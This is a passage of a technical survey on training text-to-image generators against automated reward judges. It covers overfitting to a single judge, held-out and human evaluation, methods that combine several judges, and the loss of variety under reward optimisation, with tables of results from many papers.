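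Preference optimisation lies in between. If people label the pairs, the generator is exposed only to their mistakes. If a judge labels a fixed set of pairs, the generator learns the judge's biases, as the poor safety ranking after DPO training on HPS-v2.1's feedback suggests. But the judge doesn't score the generator's new pictures during training, so the generator isn't rewarded for exaggerating a feature further. Generating and labelling new pairs after every round removes most of that protection.

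Repeated fine-tuning against one judge can make a generator worse, as Xu and colleagues found when they tested RAFT. This 2023 method generates pictures, keeps those with the highest scores and fine-tunes the generator on them. With ImageReward as the judge, people preferred the tuned generator to the original 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Some of this decline may come from training a generator on its own pictures rather than from the judge. With the same judge and starting model, people preferred the generator tuned with ReFL, another method, to the original 58.8% of the time.

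Backpropagation is probably the training method most vulnerable to flaws in the judge, because the gradient can favour changes to a picture that mean nothing to a viewer. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to reduce this vulnerability by taking gradients from a version of the reward model that is less sensitive to small changes in the picture and in the model's weights. ReFL's good result shows that the vulnerability does no great harm if training stops in time.

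Reward gradients can distort images even without any training. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) used them to steer the generator FLUX.1-dev during generation. With a reward for blueness, simple steering produced blue pictures that lost the artist or the candles from the prompt. With ImageReward and a prompt for an Indian market, simple steering brightened the lamps but left the rest washed out. Damping the reward kept the artist and gave the market more balanced colours.

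### Checking a tuned generator

A high score from the judge used in training is weak evidence that the pictures are better. Clark and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354 by training it on HPSv2, while none of the seven other generators in their comparison scored above 0.279. When they trained on PickScore instead, with HPSv2 as a held-out judge (one not used in training), the HPSv2 score rose only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2.

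In a fuller comparison, Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on one judge at a time and counted how often the tuned generator's image outscored the original's. Bold marks the judge used in training.

| Training judge | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | **57.0%** | 36.8% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| HP | 52.5% | **90.3%** | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| CLIP | 49.0% | 47.1% | **52.6%** | 46.8% |
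| HPS | 50.1% | 41.7% | 37.1% | **88.3%** |

Training the generator on HPS raised its HPS score on 88% of the prompts but its CLIP score on only 37%. CLIP is a poor judge, so this doesn't prove that the pictures got worse, but it is a good reason to look at them.

A held-out judge is most useful when it differs from the training judge in both design and data. PickScore and HPSv2, both built on CLIP, could easily both give higher scores to images with vivid colour. An object detector or a VLM asked a specific question would be a more independent check on either.

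Tracking several scores during training can show when training starts to go wrong. Black and colleagues trained a generator with ImageReward as the reward and tracked its LAION score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the LAION score dropped within 25,000 reward queries, although the images still looked good at 20,000. Developers who use a held-out score to decide when to stop training need a different one for the final test, because they have selected the generator partly for its result on the first.

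Scores can hold steady while images develop a fault that none of them measures. Liu and colleagues tracked four scores: the LAION score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. On the 202 artifact pairs, LAION and DeQA scored 0.42 and 0.51, and the other two did only moderately well, so Flow-GRPO could have introduced quite a few distortions without moving these scores much. Its 95% on GenEval also comes from the program that supplied the training reward. A generator that had learned to draw objects in a way the detector readily recognizes would do well on that test even though the prompts were new.

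A VLM can also detect signs of collapse directly. Ba and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of how images start to deteriorate in training against each judge, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. Each check costs about 1.5 cents, which is cheap enough to repeat throughout training, but the method is likely to work best on kinds of collapse that someone has already described.

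The most direct test is to have people compare pictures from two generators without knowing which generator made which picture. In Ba and colleagues' test, ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, with each pair in random order. They preferred a generator tuned on several judges to the original 76.3% of the time, to the HPS-tuned one 74.2% of the time, and to the HP-tuned one 61.3% of the time.

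Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives a rough estimate of how much each single judge helped. The HPS-tuned generator would beat the original in about 53% of human comparisons, far below its 88% win rate under its own judge. The HP-tuned generator would win about 67%, so training on one well-chosen judge can produce a real improvement.

The estimates are imprecise, however. All seven percentages published for the panel correspond to whole numbers of judgements out of 93, which suggests that each rests on about 93 judgements rather than 300. If so, the margin of error is around nine or ten points for each figure, and the 53% could be from about 36% to 69%.

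The questions annotators answer matter as much as the number of judgements they make. Here they considered prompt fidelity and visual appeal, but the published result is a single win rate for each comparison. A panel meant to catch six-fingered hands should be asked separately about artifacts, since a person comparing two attractive watercolours may never look at the hands.

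## Does combining several judges solve the problem?

A generator trained against one judge drifts toward whatever that judge rewards. Training it against several judges helps, most clearly when one detects a fault that the others miss. But a poorly chosen mixture can do worse than a single good judge, and someone still has to decide how much each aspect matters.

### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

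The usual way to combine $K$ judges is to give each one a weight and add up the scores:

$$R(x,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,r_k(x,c)$$

The weights mean little unless the judges' scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose HPSv2 gives two pictures 0.30 and 0.28, and an object detector gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are 0.80 and 1.18, and the 0.02 difference from HPSv2 hardly matters. HPSv2 would need 20 times the detector's weight for the two pictures to tie.

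Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, avoid this by applying GRPO's normalisation to each judge's scores separately before weighting them. If judge $k$'s scores for one prompt's images have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$, image $x_i$ gets

$$z_k(x_i)=\frac{r_k(x_i,c)-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

In the example, the normalised scores are +1 and −1 from HPSv2 and −1 and +1 from the detector, so equal weights now produce a tie. When Golan and colleagues instead combined the rewards before normalising, the generator still covered a similar range of trade-offs, though less evenly.

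Normalising also magnifies tiny differences, as it does in GRPO, so a gap between detector scores of 0.900 and 0.901 would count as much as one caused by a missing dog.

A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose three pictures score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on prompt fidelity and aesthetic quality. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. At least one of the first two totals is always 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced picture, although many people would prefer it to one that fails completely on either aspect.

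This limit is strict for best-of-n selection but less strict in training with a KL penalty. If the original generator makes the three pictures equally often and the weights are equal, the exact solution with $\beta=0.1$ still produces the balanced picture 23% of the time. With $\beta=0.01$, that drops to 0.3%. Multiplying the two scores, as Ba and colleagues did with ICT and HP, or taking the lower one would rank the balanced picture first.

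No formula of this kind can detect a fault that all the judges ignore. If every judge gives image C and a five-fingered version of it the same score, the totals are equal for any weights. Averaging does reduce random errors, by an amount that depends on how similar the judges are. If each judge's error has variance $s^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

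$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four judges with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and adding more judges would never bring it below half. HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP, so their errors are probably correlated, and a detector is likely to add more to HPSv2 than PickScore would.

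### Adding a judge for artifacts

Hong and colleagues tried such a pairing by training Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together, as well as on one reward at a time. They also added ArtifactReward, the small VLM with a question about artifacts that they had refined on about 200 labelled images. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave on WISE to the two sizes of Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 is an earlier method that combined four judges.

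| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
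| T2I-R1 | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.466 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| T2I-R1 + ArtifactReward | 0.344 | 0.558 | 0.520 | 0.495 | 0.645 | 0.600 |

When tuned with HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together, the larger generator did better on all three measures than it did with either judge alone or before any tuning. But its pictures still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects, flaws that neither judge reliably penalises, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the combination only partly prevents reward hacking.

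Adding ArtifactReward, which targets that gap, to HPSv2 raised the small generator's realism mark from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered its aesthetic mark from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attributed the drop to less exaggerated colours, which many people would consider an improvement. Adding ArtifactReward to Grounding DINO instead raised all three marks for both sizes of generator. A couple of hundred labels were enough to produce these gains because they covered a fault that the other judges missed.

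The size of the benefit is less certain. ArtifactReward uses a VLM to check for anomalies that affect realism, and GPT-4o's realism score probably measures much the same thing, so human ratings would be a better test. On a second benchmark, with different automated judges, ArtifactReward raised the small generator's score for perceived quality from 0.424 to 0.446 when added to HPSv2 alone, but only from 0.448 to 0.449 when added to HPSv2 and Grounding DINO.

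Whether ArtifactReward improved the larger generator overall also depends on how the scores are weighted. WISE's total gives 70% of the weight to consistency, 20% to realism and 10% to the aesthetic score. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and Grounding DINO raised that total slightly, from 0.516 to 0.523. With equal weights, the total would have fallen slightly, from 0.574 to 0.571.

### When four judges do worse than one

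Ba and colleagues repeated their test of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS with several mixtures of the four. They measured each score's win rate against the original generator, and counted how often all four scores rose together and how often all four fell.

| Training reward (weights in the order ICT : HP : CLIP : HPS) | ICT rises | HP rises | CLIP rises | HPS rises | All four rise | All four fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
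| HP alone | 52.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Sum, 1:1:1:1 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 47.4% | 83.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Sum, 2:3:2:3 | 50.8% | 56.4% | 46.5% | 86.0% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Sum, 4:4:1:1 | 52.0% | 57.2% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 56.4% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The weights had surprisingly little influence. In the 4:4:1:1 sum, HPS has only a tenth of the total weight, yet its score rose on 80% of the prompts, far more often than HP's. HPS seems to be the easiest of the four scores to raise, so the generator raised the total mainly by raising HPS. None of the sums improved all four scores as often as training on HP alone did.

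The human comparisons support the same conclusion. Annotators preferred the generator produced by Pareto-guided optimal transport to the original, the HP-tuned generator and the one tuned on the 2:3:2:3 sum, and it won most often against the last, at 79.6%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the generator tuned on HP alone would beat the one tuned on the sum in about 71% of comparisons, and the one tuned on the sum would be no clear improvement on the original. Each win rate probably rests on only about 93 judgements, so the 71% could be anywhere from 56% to 82%. Even so, tuning on one good judge probably worked better than tuning on a sum that mixed it with weaker ones.

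Pareto-guided optimal transport replaces the single total with a set of targets for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and all the judges score them. The method keeps every picture that no other picture matches or beats on all the scores. These pictures form the Pareto front, which is the set of best trade-offs the generator can already reach for that prompt.

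During training, the method matches new pictures to points on the front so as to minimize the total squared distance between their scores. Suppose the front has points at (0.7, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7), and two new pictures score (0.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5). Matching each picture to the nearer point gives a total of 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, while the opposite matching gives 0.32. Backpropagation then moves each picture toward its own target, so a picture that is stronger on one aspect can keep that strength.

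When GPT-4o's regular checks detect early signs of collapse, the method drops the judge responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Only ICT and HP remained after this process. From then on, the method uses higher-scoring pictures from the current batch as targets, which lets the generator move past the original front.

Both scores rose on 48.0% of the prompts, compared with 36.2% after training on HP alone. Without the matching step, the figure was much lower, although the paper lists both 18.2% and 28.3% for what appears to be the same variant. Building the fronts takes two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step takes 3% longer.

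The most successful mixture in this comparison used two judges instead of four. All four weighted sums included CLIP and HPS, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the matching and how much from dropping the weak judges. A plain sum of ICT and HP would have been a useful comparison.

### Training separate generators and joining them

Another approach keeps the judges separate during training. *VersaT2I* (Guo, Chai and colleagues, 2024) trained one adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of four aspects: aesthetic quality, prompt fidelity, geometry (such as perspective) and low-level quality (such as blur and noise). The generator made eight pictures for each of about 12,000 prompts. A separate judge for each aspect picked the best picture for each prompt, and the adapter for that aspect learned from the picks that passed a threshold. Only 878 pictures passed for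 low-level quality, compared with 5,986 for geometry.

To join the adapters, a small network called a gate decides how much of each to use at each layer:

$$o=W_0x+\sum_{i=1}^{4}G_i(x)\,\Delta W_i\,x$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for aspect $i$, and $G_i(x)$ is that adapter's share. In the table's rows for DDPO and for one adapter at a time, each column's result comes from a separate generator.

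| Generator | Training | Aesthetic quality | Prompt fidelity | Geometry | Low-level quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | None | 3.89 | 81.27 | 0.26 | 0.623 |
| | DDPO, one reward at a time | 3.87 | 81.45 | 0.26 | 0.624 |
| | One adapter at a time | 3.90 | 81.87 | 0.28 | 0.624 |
| | Adapters averaged | 3.89 | 81.31 | 0.24 | 0.621 |
| | Adapters joined by the gate | 3.91 | 81.58 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
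| SDXL | None | 4.26 | 83.32 | 0.32 | 0.660 |
| | DDPO, one reward at a time | 4.29 | 83.91 | 0.31 | 0.664 |
| | One adapter at a time | 4.30 | 84.29 | 0.35 | 0.663 |
| | Adapters averaged | 4.27 | 83.91 | 0.33 | 0.660 |
| | Adapters joined by the gate | 4.29 | 84.18 | 0.34 | 0.661 |

The gate preserved more of the gains than simple averaging did. On SDXL, the gated generator kept 0.86 of the 0.97 points gained on prompt fidelity, and the averaged one kept 0.59. But all the gains are small, and the same judges apparently chose the training pictures and produced these scores. The table also can't show whether training for aesthetic quality damaged prompt fidelity, because each single-reward figure comes from a separate generator.

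The gate learns how to divide the weight by getting better at reconstructing training pictures, not from people's priorities. An extra term favours equal shares, and adding it cut the aesthetic adapter's share from 71% to 43%.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, join complete generators while they are making a picture. At each denoising step, generator $i$ predicts a bell curve for the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The method combines the curves using weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

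$$\sigma^2=\left(\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i$$

If two generators have equal weights but variances of 1 and 4, the first contributes 80% of the mean because its prediction is more precise. The weights can change from one picture to the next without retraining. The formula is exact for a version of the training objective that treats each step separately, provided each generator is optimal for its own reward.

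The test used two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one tuned for ImageReward and the other for VILA, an aesthetic score. The "averaged" columns show the results of averaging the two networks' weights.

| Weight on ImageReward | ImageReward, joined | VILA, joined | ImageReward, averaged | VILA, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
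| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.65 | −0.12 |

The original generator scored 0.22 and −0.15, so every joined version improved both scores. However, one picture took 10.1 seconds instead of 5.1 because two generators have to run, and each extra judge would add another generator. The prompts were all about unusual colours, such as a purple dog, so the results may not carry over to counts or anatomy. Joining also can't repair a fault that both generators share. If both predict the same six-fingered hand at every step, any weighted combination of them will too.

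### Giving the generator the scores as an input

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) use the judges before any tuning. They scored 16 million training images with seven judges and trained a small generator from scratch on the images, captions and scores. The generator learns what images with low and high scores look like, and the user asks for high scores when generating a new image. To put the judges on a common scale, the researchers sorted each judge's scores into bins that hold equal numbers of images, so a judge whose scores lie close together has as much influence as one whose scores are spread out.

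When making a picture, the generator predicts a velocity for the desired scores $s^+$ and another for the lowest scores $s^-$, and moves away from the second:

$$\hat v=(1+\gamma)\,v(x_t,c,s^+)-\gamma\,v(x_t,c,s^-)$$

A larger $\gamma$ pushes harder toward high scores. To see what the combination adds, Dufour and colleagues also trained generators with one judge each.

| Scores used in training | GenEval | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
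|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 | 0.212 |
| LAION aesthetic | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 | 0.209 |
| ImageReward | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 | 0.214 |
| HPSv2 | 56 | 5.47 | 0.90 | 0.215 |
| PickScore | 57 | 5.16 | 0.76 | 0.216 |
| CLIP | 57 | 5.04 | 0.73 | 0.214 |
| VQAScore | 57 | 4.88 | 0.64 | 0.212 |
| SciScore (scientific accuracy) | 58 | 4.62 | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| All seven | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.220 |

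Training on the LAION predictor alone lowered the GenEval score by 19 points. Training on all seven judges avoided that loss and kept most of the aesthetic gain. It didn't improve GenEval beyond what most single judges achieved, so the benefit is combining a comparable GenEval score with better aesthetics. The generator trained on all seven also scored higher on ImageReward and PickScore than the generators trained on each of those alone. Perhaps the judges reward some of the same qualities, so that training on one helps with another, much as learning several aspects together helped the MPS judge.

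Combining the scores still leaves a trade-off between aesthetics and prompt fidelity. A version of the model trained partly on detailed synthetic captions scored 68 on GenEval with all seven target scores set to the maximum. Lowering the aesthetic target to 0.625 of the maximum raised GenEval to 75 and ImageReward from 1.11 to 1.18, but reduced the LAION aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24. Dufour and colleagues chose 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval result, so the gain may be slightly inflated. Still, setting every target to the maximum was clearly not the best way to get the right objects in the image.

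ParetoSlider adds the same kind of control to an existing generator. For each prompt during tuning, it draws a random weight for each judge and gives these weights to the generator as an extra input. It computes a separate training loss for each judge and adds the losses using the same weights. Afterwards, a user can move a slider between the rewards without retraining.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Golan and colleagues found that one such generator offered better trade-offs between photorealism and sketching than several generators trained with fixed weights, which tended to collapse into one of the two styles. Their text-to-image tests were mostly about style, where the conflict is real, since a picture can't be fully a photograph and fully a sketch. The right number of dogs, good colours and five-fingered hands can all appear in the same picture, so the aim there is to improve every aspect,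 and the style tests don't show whether an adjustable trade-off helps with that.

Training one generator on several rewards usually lowers its score on each a little. *PromptRL* (2026) compares three specialists with a single generator trained on all three rewards without tuned weights. The combined generator scored 0.93 on GenEval against the specialist's 0.97, 0.96 against 0.98 on text rendering, and 23.94 against 24.05 on PickScore. Most users would accept these losses to avoid running three generators.

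### What developers of image models use

Published technical reports show developers moving toward several judges, though some have relied on one. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a single reward model that takes a prompt and two images and judges whether the first image is better. Instead of using human labels, its developers built pairs from real photographs and the generator's own pictures at different stages of training, presumably assuming that later pictures are better than earlier ones and that real photographs are best.

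Making one judge larger is the main alternative to adding more. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing the CLIP reward model of Seedream 2.0 with a VLM and scaling it from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. Larger versions judged better. *RewardDance* (2025) used judges of up to 26 billion parameters to train Seedream, and the full-size generator benefited from larger judges at least as much as a version with a fifth of its parameters. A larger judge can become more accurate on every aspect at once, which adding a weak judge can't achieve, but it may still weigh the aspects badly.

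Alibaba's Qwen team uses separate judges and explains why. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe three for text-to-image generation, all fine-tuned from Qwen models:

- The prompt-fidelity judge ignores beauty, on the grounds that a stunning picture of the wrong thing is a failure. It checks objects and counts first, then attributes, positions and actions, and an image that fails the most important checks can't get a high score.
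- The aesthetic judge covers composition, lighting and texture.
- The portrait judge covers faces, skin, hair and anatomy, including the number of fingers, because the team found general aesthetic scoring insufficient for pictures of people.

The portrait judge could catch the sixth finger in image C. But it also explicitly rewards attractive faces, so it may strengthen the bias that Mannering and colleagues found in scorers trained on votes. For example, someone who asks for an ordinary-looking woman with an umbrella might get an unusually attractive one.

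All three judges learn from scores on a five-point scale instead of preference pairs. Xu, Gao and colleagues found that a generator trained with such judges made pictures with finer texture and fewer artifacts. However, their evidence consists of example pictures, and the two groups of annotators followed different instructions. A shared scale also makes scores easier to add. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) mentions calibrating the judges to comparable scales and adjusting their weights during training, so that the generator doesn't over-optimise one aspect. The later report also sets different weights for different categories of prompt.

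The tuned generator gained 78 Elo points in a public arena for text-to-image models, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes against the version before tuning. On Qwen-Image-Bench it rose by 2.6 points to 57.8. Both comparisons are with the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from having three judges.

*WeLM-Image* (November 2026) uses four separately trained VLM judges, for prompt fidelity, aesthetic quality, rendered text and natural appearance. The text judge penalises any visible writing when the prompt isn't compatible with text. That rule would be hard to learn from votes on overall preference, since stray lettering decides few of them. For comparative judgements, the developers trained a model on pairs of images, used it to compare each image with several others for the same prompt, and then trained a faster judge to predict the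 resulting score from one image.

A single model can produce separate scores, as Z-Reward shows. Developers who train separate judges can replace one without retraining the rest, but they have to run them all. If a training run makes 16 images for each of 10,000 prompts, four judges have to do 640,000 evaluations in total, compared with 160,000 for one judge.

### Choosing the weights and exploiting them

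Finding good weights by trial takes a lot of work, because testing each combination properly would require a full training run and a human comparison. With weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, four judges give 286 combinations and seven give 8,008. ParetoSlider and the methods that join generators during denoising make it easy to try different weights, but someone still has to look at the images and choose.

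Weighting judges equally favors qualities that several of them respond to. Four of the seven judges in MIRO respond strongly to how attractive a picture is: the LAION predictor, HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. Equal weights therefore give attractiveness more than half of the total weight.

A mixture also lets a model gain reward by giving up a difficult aspect in exchange for an easy one, which it couldn't do with any single judge. Suppose three judges like Qwen's score the umbrella pictures from 1 to 5, with equal weights. Image A has only one dog, so the prompt-fidelity judge limits it to 2, but it gets 5 for aesthetic quality and 5 as a portrait, for a total of 12. Image B gets 5 for prompt fidelity and 3 for each of the others, for a total of 11. Training would then favour the picture with the missing dog, even though the prompt-fidelity judge scored both pictures correctly, because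 the limit applies only to that judge's score and the other two scores make up for it.

A developer can prevent that exchange by rejecting any image whose prompt-fidelity score is below 3, whatever its total score. But this rule relies heavily on the prompt-fidelity judge. If that judge counts two overlapping dogs as one, the rule rejects a correct image, however highly the other judges score it.

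## What can no score for a single image capture?

All the judges described so far score one picture at a time or compare two. Some qualities belong to a larger set of pictures, so a generator can lose them while every picture it makes still scores well.

Suppose two generators each make 100 pictures for the prompt "a nurse". The first makes men and women of various ages and ethnicities, in hospitals, clinics and homes. The second makes 100 copies of one good picture of a young woman on a ward. If every picture scores 8 out of 10, no calculation on the scores can tell the two sets apart. The scores miss the second set's lack of variety because it shows only when someone looks at several pictures together.

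A judge that receives the whole set can measure its variety. One common measure, the Vendi score, compares every pair of pictures and records their similarity in a matrix $K$, with 1 for identical pictures. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$ for $n$ pictures, the score is

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

This works like a count of distinct pictures. A hundred copies of one picture score 1, and a hundred pictures with nothing in common score 100. If 90 are copies of one picture and 10 are copies of another with nothing in common with it, the score is about 1.4.

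A hundred very different pictures of young women would get a high Vendi score without being demographically balanced. To check the balance, one has to count the images of each group and compare the counts with a target. People disagree about the target, which could be an even split or the actual share of men among working nurses.

### Which aspects need more than one picture

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues compared 26 generators on twelve aspects in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023). The table sorts these aspects by what a judge would need in order to measure them.

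| Aspects | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Prompt fidelity, realism, aesthetics, reasoning (objects, counts and positions), knowledge, toxicity | One picture and its prompt |
| Fairness, robustness, multilinguality | Scores for matching sets of prompts, such as the same captions with typos or in Hindi |
| Demographic bias | Many pictures for the same prompt |
| Originality | The picture and the earlier works it might copy |
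| Efficiency | The time the generator took |

A judge that scores single images can cover half of the list and help with the second row. If images average 0.8 on prompt fidelity for English captions and 0.6 for the same captions in Hindi, the judge's scores are enough to reveal the gap once someone compares the averages. But a training run that rewards each image separately doesn't include that comparison.

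Originality is harder to score from a single image. Lee and colleagues had people rate how original each image was and used a detector to look for watermarks. A close copy of an obscure illustration could pass both checks if it had no watermark and the raters didn't know the original.

### Why training on scores reduces variety

The loss of variety can be derived from the usual training objective with its KL penalty. For one prompt, let $q_i$ be the original probability of picture $i$, $r_i$ its score and $p_i$ its probability after training. The objective is then

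$$\sum_i p_i r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \sum_i p_i=1$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one picture to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $p_i$ must be the same for every picture:

$$r_i-\beta\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\beta=\text{constant}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two pictures, this gives

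$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{q_1}{q_2}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

If two pictures are equally likely before tuning and their scores differ by 1, a generator tuned with $\beta=1$ splits 73 to 27 between them in favor of the higher-scoring one. With $\beta=0.1$, the higher-scoring picture gets more than 99.99%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the generator makes only the single highest-scoring picture (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Dirac Delta*). Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, in which $\beta$ corresponds to temperature (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

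A small bias in the judge can therefore become a large imbalance in the set. Suppose 80% of the original generator's nurses are women, and the judge scores pictures of women 0.2 higher on average. If we treat the two groups as two pictures, $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by $e^2$, which makes about 97% of the nurses women. A judge that gave both groups equal scores, as MJ-Bench's bias test requires, would leave the original imbalance at 80 to 20.

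Training without a penalty leads to the same place gradually. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a generator's output into kinds of picture. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, its share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\big(\bar r_k-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over everything the generator makes. The solution multiplies each kind's original share by $e^{\bar r_k t}$ and rescales, so in this simplified model training for a time $t$ has the same effect as a penalty with $\beta=1/t$. That helps explain why some researchers think the penalty may do no more than stopping early.

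Real training can lose more variety than the exact solution does. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that the penalty acts only on pictures the generator still makes, so once the generator has stopped making pictures of male nurses, no update brings them back.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-return objective itself and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. Outcomes then appear in proportion to their rewards, so scores of 8 and 7 would give a split of 53 to 47. This would be awkward with Bradley-Terry scores because they have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to both scores would preserve the difference between them but move the split closer to even.

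### How much variety generators lose

Liu, Li and colleagues measured the loss by training two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore. Their own method, DRIFT, is in the last row. The rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Vendi score, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 1.5 | Vendi score, SD 3.5 Medium | Reward, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 0.27 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 36.9 | 0.59 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
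| GRPO with a KL penalty | 43.7 | 0.55 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 41.4 | 0.65 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 44.9 | 0.92 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

GRPO cut the variety of both generators by about half. The KL penalty prevented only 16% of that loss for the older generator and 8% for the newer one. A stronger penalty would presumably have preserved more variety but lowered the reward.

Some of the loss of variety is probably welcome. If half of a generator's umbrella pictures have one dog and half have two, the missing dogs count as variety that good training should remove. The Vendi score can't distinguish this loss from a loss of variety in faces, settings or camera angles. This second, harmful loss matters most to someone who asks for several pictures to choose from. It also weakens best-of-n selection, since 50 nearly identical candidates give the judge little to choose between.

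The evidence of harm is more direct for faces. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. After three passes through the training data, the faces were noticeably younger and more often female, and their predicted attractiveness was higher and more uniform.

A generator can lose variety even when the prompts specify it. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,200 prompts that name particular kinds of face, artistic style, layout or photographic tone. After Flow-GRPO training with HPS-v2.1 as the reward, the generator FLUX fell from 0.179 to 0.044 on the paper's measure of style coverage and from 0.408 to 0.168 on its measure of variety in tone. Many prompts for different people produced nearly the same face.

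A judge that scores one picture at a time could catch most of this, because a glossy colour picture is wrong for a prompt that says "black and white". Adding CLIP to the reward brought style coverage back up to 0.133 and tone to 0.316. But any nurse satisfies the prompt "a nurse", so a better judge of prompt fidelity wouldn't help there.

### Rewarding variety directly

Since late 2025, several methods have added variety to the reward. DiverseGRPO measures how different the pictures for one prompt look, sorts them into clusters and gives each picture a bonus of

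$$E_i=\sqrt{N/n_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n_k$ is the size of the picture's cluster. If 15 of 16 nurses face the camera and one appears in profile, the profile gets a bonus of 4 and the others about 1.03. In one of the training runs, this kept a rare side view of an elephant from dying out.

The method also changes when the penalty applies. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in the finished pictures. But the usual KL formula divides by the amount of noise, which makes the penalty weakest in those steps. They remove this division and apply the penalty only in the first four steps. Variety was 14% to 19% higher than with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, and quality scores were slightly higher.

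The bonus depends only on rarity, so a rare picture with a mangled hand also gets it, and only the quality score penalizes the hand. DRIFT limits this risk by capping its bonus. It also adds noise to the prompt's vector during training, and generates twice as many pictures as it needs so that it can train on a group that resemble one another. This selection helps preserve variety because it leaves out pictures with extreme rewards, which would otherwise pull the generator quickly toward one type.

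Liu, Li and colleagues present a proof that DRIFT's bonus doesn't change which generator is best. This is hard to reconcile with their calculation, in which the bonus adds up to the variety of the finished pictures. By that calculation, a generator with slightly lower reward but more variety can have the higher total, which is presumably why the method helps.

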